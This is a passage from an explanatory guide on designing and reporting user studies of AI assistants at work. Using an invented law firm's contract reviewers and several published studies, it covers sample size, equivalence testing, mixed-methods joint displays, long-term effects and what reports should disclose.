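Researchers who want to show that two ways of working are equal need to decide how large a difference they could ignore. Suppose the invented firm later compares its assistant with a cheaper one and would accept a difference in review time of up to 5%. The twelve reviewers take equally long with both on average, so the time ratio is 1.00. If the ratios vary as much as before, the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 1.16, so the cheaper assistant could still be faster or slower by more than 5%.

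An equivalence test formalizes this comparison by testing separately whether the ratio is above 0.95 and whether it is below 1.05, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between those limits. With twelve reviewers the 90% interval is 0.88 to 1.13, so the firm cannot conclude that the assistants are equivalent, even though the averages are identical. It would need about 195 reviewers to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no difference. If it cares only whether the cheaper assistant is slower, it can drop the lower limit, and about 150 reviewers would be enough.

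The firm has to choose the limits before it sees the results, because almost any two tools will count as equivalent if the limits are wide enough. If it did not plan an equivalence test, it can still report the interval and let readers judge whether the differences it includes matter to them.

### What 5, 12, 40 and 200 people can support

This table assumes the same design and spread as the invented study. The last column shows the 95% interval if the study found a 10% time saving.

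| Reviewers | Saving it can detect with 80% power | Interval around a measured 10% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% saving to 21% slowdown |
| 12 | 19% | 23% saving to 5% slowdown |
| 40 | 10% | 17% saving to 3% saving |
| 200 | 5% | 13% saving to 7% saving |

Five reviewers can reveal common faults in the assistant and show whether the instructions, tasks and timing work. Their average time ratio is of little use unless the effect is enormous.

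A sample of twelve can establish a large effect or rule one out. If a supplier promises that its assistant halves review time, the invented study is enough to reject the claim for these reviewers and contracts, because the lower end of the firm's interval is a time ratio of 0.74 and halving would require 0.5. Twelve sessions are also few enough for a researcher to watch every recording and work out what went wrong in each.

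With 40 reviewers, the firm could base a purchase on a time saving of around 10%, but it could not say much about who benefits. If 20 were senior and 20 junior, the study would have 80% power to detect a difference between the groups only if one group's time ratio were about 19% lower than the other's.

A study with 200 reviewers could measure a 5% saving or show that two assistants are practically equal. A comparison of 100 senior and 100 junior reviewers could detect a difference of about 9%. A large sample narrows the interval around an estimate, but it does not correct errors caused by a bad baseline or unrepresentative contracts.

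### When experts are scarce

Some professions have few members, who have little time. Caine gives astronauts and surgeons as examples. She accepts that feasibility may determine the sample size for such groups, and recommends reporting the sample size calculated in a power analysis, how many people took part and what prevented a larger study. A study of eight surgeons can be more useful to a hospital than one of 80 students, since the students may not know which of the assistant's mistakes would matter in an operation.

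Researchers can learn more from a small group by having each person work in both conditions on several tasks. This is especially effective when the group includes everyone the researchers want to know about. A firm that employs only these twelve reviewers and is deciding only for them does not need to generalise to other people. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between contracts and from day-to-day variation in each reviewer's performance, and giving each reviewer more contracts can reduce both.

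A small study can also be the first test of a new tool, and Caine argues that others should then repeat it. So that the results can be combined, researchers should publish each participant's result in each condition, with consent and without identifying anyone. Three hospitals that each test eight surgeons on similar tasks could then analyse all 24 surgeons' results together, as long as each hospital publishes its results even when they are disappointing.

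## Reading the four kinds of evidence together

The invented firm now has times, workload ratings, quality scores and interviews from the same twelve reviewers. With the assistant, reviewers on average finished each contract 8.9 minutes sooner and missed two more planted problems. These separate averages don't show whether the reviewers who saved time were the ones who missed more problems.

### One row per person

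A joint display, a table that sets numbers and interview findings side by side, can show this. *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* points out that the table is easy to build if researchers matched the two kinds of data when they collected them. *Evaluating R2Play, A Novel Multidomain Return-to-Play Assessment Tool for Concussion* used one to compare questionnaire scores, recordings, interviews and field notes from the same participants.

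The firm's table has one row per reviewer. Each number is her invented result with the assistant minus her result with the search tool.

| Reviewer | Minutes | Raw TLX | Problems missed | How she said she used the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −32 | −15 | +5 | Stopped opening clauses halfway through |
| 7 | −27 | −12 | +3 | Opened only the clauses it flagged |
| 5 | −21 | −10 | +3 | Opened only the clauses it flagged |
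| 1 | −15 | −6 | +2 | Checked answers that surprised her |
| 10 | −15 | −7 | +2 | Opened only the clauses it flagged |
| 9 | −13 | −5 | +2 | Checked payment clauses |
| 2 | −10 | −8 | +3 | Opened only the clauses it flagged |
| 11 | −5 | −3 | +2 | Checked about half of its answers |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | +1 | Read most of the contract as well |
| 8 | +4 | +3 | 0 | Checked every clause |
| 4 | +9 | +7 | 0 | Checked every clause |
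| 12 | +18 | +10 | +1 | Checked every clause |
| Mean | −8.9 | −4.0 | +2.0 | |

The reviewers who saved the most time with the assistant also had the largest increase in missed problems (correlation 0.86, interval 0.56 to 0.96). Differences between the two contracts can't easily explain this, because a reviewer who had the harder contract with the assistant would tend to save less time and miss more. The firm therefore can't count on keeping the time saving if it tells reviewers to be more careful. At the ten minutes per missed clause assumed earlier, all twelve reviewers lose between 3 and 28 minutes overall.

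The average fall in workload is uncertain (interval from 8.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher), and it came from the people who saved time. Reviewer 3 found the work much easier, probably because she did less of it.

*Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* suggests checking whether interviews confirm, add to or contradict the numbers. Reviewer 3's account fits her numbers. Reviewer 12 said she checked every clause, but she missed one more problem with the assistant than with the search tool, so the firm should look at her recording.

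### Patterns with more than one explanation

Some combinations of results come up often, and each has at least two plausible explanations.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Faster but more demanding | Checking answers is hard work, or the assistant did the easy parts and left the hard ones | Ask for effort ratings during the task and match them to what the person was doing |
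| Easier but no faster | People spent the saved time checking or waiting, or they worked as before and rated the assistant kindly | Use recordings to divide up the time in both conditions |
| Faster with lower quality | People believed wrong answers, or they never looked at what the assistant left out | Sort the mistakes by what the assistant had said about each one |
| Liked but without measured benefit | People were being polite, or the assistant has a benefit that the study missed | See who still uses it months later, and check whether the confidence intervals leave room for a useful benefit |

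Before trying to explain why work was faster but more demanding on average, researchers should check whether individual participants showed both effects. The averages can show this pattern when half the participants worked faster and the other half found the work harder. In the invented example of twelve reviewers, no one both worked faster and had a higher workload.

### A chatbot and a dashboard compared

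*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (May 2026) reports all four kinds of evidence. Its 20 participants came from two universities, in Italy and the UK. Eighteen had a computer science background, and none was recruited as an industrial manager. Participants answered questions about a simulated factory using either a commercial dashboard of charts and tables or a chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4o.

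In two tasks, people had to find a fact, either the day in February when the factory used the most energy or how long one welding machine stood idle in the first week of March. In the other two, they had to make a decision, either which cutting machine would benefit most from switching itself off when idle or which machines should handle an urgent order. Each person did one task of each kind with each interface, so for each task, ten people used the chatbot and the other ten used the dashboard.

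| Task | Time ratio (chatbot ÷ dashboard) | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Interval for difference in raw TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest energy use | 0.59 | 90% | 90% | −30.8 to −1.7 |
| 2. Idle time | 1.08 | 80% | 40% | −15.0 to 0.0 |
| 3. Power-down | 0.54 | 82% | 57% | −31.7 to 2.5 |
| 4. Urgent order | 1.30 | 90% | 78% | −19.2 to 8.8 |

The accuracy figures are derived from the paper's published differences and test statistics. For the first two tasks, accuracy is the share of correct answers; for the others, it is an average score, with 100% for choosing the best option and 0% for the worst.

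Four of these twelve comparisons were significant, all in the chatbot's favour: time on tasks 1 and 3, accuracy on task 3 and workload on task 1. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for twelve tests would raise the smallest p-value from 0.0089 to 0.11, so none of the four would remain significant.

The researchers conclude that the chatbot's benefits may vary across tasks. The times seem to support this, but the same ten people used the chatbot for tasks 1 and 3, while the other ten used it for tasks 2 and 4. If the first ten were simply faster workers, the chatbot would look fast on tasks 1 and 3 and slow on tasks 2 and 4, which is the pattern in the table. Combining two tasks of the same kind removes this problem, because each person then counts once with each interface:

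time ratio for finding facts = √(0.592 × 1.083) = 0.80

time ratio for decisions = √(0.536 × 1.302) = 0.84

By this calculation, the chatbot saved a similar share of time on both kinds of task. Calculating a confidence interval would require the individual times, and with 20 people the interval would probably be wide. The study therefore provides weak evidence that the chatbot saved time and hardly any evidence that the saving depended on the kind of task.

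A difference between the groups can't explain the accuracy results so easily, because chatbot users did at least as well on all four tasks. Their average workload was also lower on all four. However, several participants said that they got lost in the dashboard or had to learn how to use it. Computer science students probably had much more practice with chatbots. The ratings support the claim that the chatbot was easier for people new to the dashboard, but a manager who uses the dashboard every day might find the two equally easy.

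In the interviews and accompanying questionnaire, 12 people rated the chatbot more useful, two rated the dashboard more useful and six rated them equally. When speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. When they needed high confidence in the information, 18 said they would choose the dashboard and nobody the chatbot. The paper reports a p-value of 1.0 for this last result because it used a one-sided test for a preference for the chatbot. A two-sided test would give a p-value below 0.0001, so this is the study's clearest result.

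Participants said the dashboard let them see the underlying values, while some asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changed. These accounts support the conclusion that people value a dashboard for verification, but they do not show that verifying with one improves their answers, and the dashboard users were no more accurate. The researchers sensibly recommend combining the two interfaces, but nobody in the study used both on the same task.

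Some of the praise may also have been polite, because the researcher who ran the sessions had built the chatbot. The paper discloses that another author holds a senior position at the dashboard's maker.

The paper reports time, accuracy and workload separately. The researchers had logs and recordings of every session, so they could still check whether the people who repeated their questions took longer or gave better answers.

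### What slowed three of the reviewers

Reviewers 4, 8 and 12 were slower with the assistant, and all three said they had checked every clause against the source. If they did, the logs should show that they opened nearly all 80 clauses in each invented contract, and the reviewers should have missed about as many problems as they did with the search tool.

| Reviewer | Clauses opened, search tool | Clauses opened, assistant | Problems missed, search tool | Problems missed, assistant |
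|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 | 79 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 77 | 78 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 76 | 61 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean of the other nine | 76 | 60 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The account holds for reviewers 4 and 8. They did their usual review and also consulted the assistant, which explains why they took longer. It does not hold for reviewer 12, who left 19 clauses unopened. The chat log shows that she opened every clause the assistant named, and in the recording she spends 14 minutes looking for clauses that it had summarised without quoting. Her claim about "every clause" was true only of the clauses the assistant mentioned. The interviewer could have learned this by asking, "Every clause in the contract, or every clause it mentioned?"

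The logs can contradict a claim of careful checking but can't prove it, because a clause can be on the screen without anyone reading it. The unchanged scores of two reviewers are also weak evidence that full checking prevents the extra misses.

The missed problems can also show whether reviewers believed wrong answers or skipped what the assistant left out. These are the totals for all twelve:

| | Search tool | Assistant |
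|---|---|---|
| Missed in clauses the reviewer never opened | 9 | 31 |
| Missed in clauses she opened | 27 | 29 |
| Total | 36 | 60 |

Of the 24 extra misses, 22 were in unopened clauses. The assistant's output did not mention 26 of the 31 problems in the first row of the last column, and it wrongly cleared the other five. Skipping clauses is therefore the better explanation for the extra misses. Checking the assistant's answers more carefully would not have caught most of these problems, but a list of the clauses it had not commented on might have.

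The firm can now write its conclusion:

Twelve reviewers took an estimated 13.5% less time per contract with the assistant than with the search tool alone, but the interval runs from 27% less to 2% more. With the assistant, they also missed about two more of the 20 planted problems per contract (interval 1.1 to 2.9), mostly in clauses they never opened.

The conclusion leaves out workload because the average change is uncertain and workload was not the main outcome. It also leaves out the idea that full checking would solve the problem, because the firm thought of it after seeing the results and would need another study to test it.

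### From a session to ordinary work

The firm wants to know what happens over a year of normal work. Its reviewers had used the assistant for only a practice task and one contract, and they may get better at using it. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), which studied the acceptance of Microsoft 365 Copilot, found that people saw more benefit in the assistant as they gained experience, although the system changed little. The researchers think users had learned which parts of their work it did well. The study measured perceived benefits, so it doesn't establish that people worked faster.

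Practice can also make people less careful. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at Alibaba, agents increasingly used the assistant's suggestions in full, while partial use stayed about the same. They may have learned when its suggestions were good, or stopped reading them closely. The amount of practice varied, as 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat.

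The best evidence on novelty comes from a much larger trial, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. Copilot can summarise emails and meetings and draft text inside Microsoft's office software. The share of these workers who used it peaked at 55% in the first weeks and settled at about 37% a week in the last two months. The time they spent on email fell in the first month and stayed lower for the rest of the trial, so the saving did not disappear with the novelty.

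The size of that saving depends on whose time it describes:

| Workers | Reduction in weekly email time |
|---|---|
| Everyone offered Copilot | 1.3 hours |
| The 80% of them who used it, in the November 2025 version of the paper | 2 hours |
| Those who used it in at least half of the weeks | 3.6 hours |

Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should use the first estimate of time saved. The last estimate, 3.6 hours, uses the method described earlier for estimating the effect of use, which assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users saved time too, that estimate is too high.

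Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they were probably doing similar work in less time. But the trial recorded only activity in Microsoft's software. Dillon and colleagues could not see what anyone wrote, so they had no quality score, and they did not collect workload ratings or hold interviews. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which Dillon and colleagues say reviewed the paper only for privacy.

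Copilot did not change the time people spent in meetings, even though they used it there more than anywhere else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggested that better meetings might lead workers to move more work into them, which would cancel out any time saved. Dillon and colleagues later checked whether people attended different kinds of meetings and found little change. They preferred the explanation that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few of those colleagues had Copilot. A laboratory study of people working alone can't reveal this obstacle.

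Copilot use also varied widely between firms. Workers who were offered it used it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained much more of the variation than the type of work they had done before, perhaps because firms differed in training or management. The invented firm's results may therefore not apply to another law firm, even one that reviews the same contracts.

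People may also start using an assistant for tasks the study didn't test. In Merali's experiment, AI raised quality by 0.82 points out of 7 on analytical tasks and by 0.27 on "agentic" ones, which involve several steps and other tools. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but it gives no reason to assume that a benefit in one kind of work carries over to another. If the firm's reviewers begin drafting contracts with the assistant, the firm needs a new test. It also needs one for each new model version, though that test can be small. The firm could keep two contracts with planted problems that nobody has seen, and check which problems each new version leaves out.

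*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, the survey that found practically no link between time saved and output, concludes that workers used the time they saved mainly to rest during working hours. It covered 5,512 Korean workers in 2025. Those who had used AI for work in the past week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8%, although about half reported little or no change. These findings all rely on the workers' own estimates. Copilot users in the trial spent less time on email outside working hours, which also benefits the worker without necessarily giving the employer more output.

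The firm could investigate this by giving the assistant to half of its reviewers, chosen at random, three months before the others. It would then compare the two groups on contracts completed, senior lawyers' corrections and hours worked. Given the extra misses, a senior lawyer should check a sample of the contracts from the start.

### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a study of an assistant only if they know what the assistant was. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 authors of papers on systems that use language models, most of whom had also reviewed such papers. The interviewees felt that a positive user study no longer convinces reviewers, who worry about hype and examples that show the system at its best.

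The interviews also give some reason to suspect that papers leave out problems with prompts. One author described how a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, but the published paper did not mention the disruption. Others were reluctant to describe how they had developed their prompts, because the process was mostly trial and error.

From these interviews and comments by six senior researchers, Felix Navarro and colleagues recommend that authors:

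- name the exact model and version
- publish the prompts on which the paper's claims depend
- show how data passes through the system, with example inputs and outputs
- test the model's part separately on representative inputs, if the claims rely on it
- describe how the system fails
- explain why it needs a language model at all.

They reject others' proposal that authors be required to publish every prompt. A system with several agents may use hundreds of prompts, and most interviewees thought a simple summary button needs little documentation. They also think researchers in their field usually need to recreate a way of interacting with a system rather than its exact performance.

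That is reasonable for a paper that presents a new interface, but a study that reports a time saving or an error rate makes a claim about performance. A single instruction, such as "list only serious problems", could change how many clauses a reviewer misses. Researchers who make such claims should publish all the prompts that participants' results depended on, in an online supplement if necessary. If a supplier keeps its prompts secret, they should disclose this and give the date of each session, so that readers can at least tell which version people used.

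The recommendations reflect the opinions of a small group, mostly students, and nobody has tested whether following them helps readers judge a paper. They also concern the system more than the experiment. For a study like the invented firm's, readers also need the following:

| What to state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Who took part, how researchers found them, and their experience with the work, the assistant and the baseline tool | Whether the results apply to other staff |
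| Which tools each condition allowed, and how much training people had | What the difference between conditions measures |
| When the clock started and stopped, and what happened to unfinished tasks | Whether the time includes checking |
| The NASA-TLX version, scale and wording, with all six items | Whether a change in one item hides a change in another |
| How scorers judged quality, and whether they knew the condition | Whether faster work was also worse |
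| The planned main outcome, every other outcome, and all exclusions | Whether the authors picked a lucky result |
| The interview questions, and who asked them | Whether the questions or politeness shaped the answers |
| Who built, sold or paid for the tools | Who gains from a favourable result |

The most useful addition is a file with one row per person and task, giving the condition, order, time, ratings and quality score. With this file from the dashboard study, anyone could calculate the missing interval for the chatbot's time saving. Participants have to agree to the file being shared, and in a firm with twelve reviewers, colleagues may recognise them even if their names are removed. The firm could then leave out job titles and experience, or share the file only with researchers who agree to keep it confidential.
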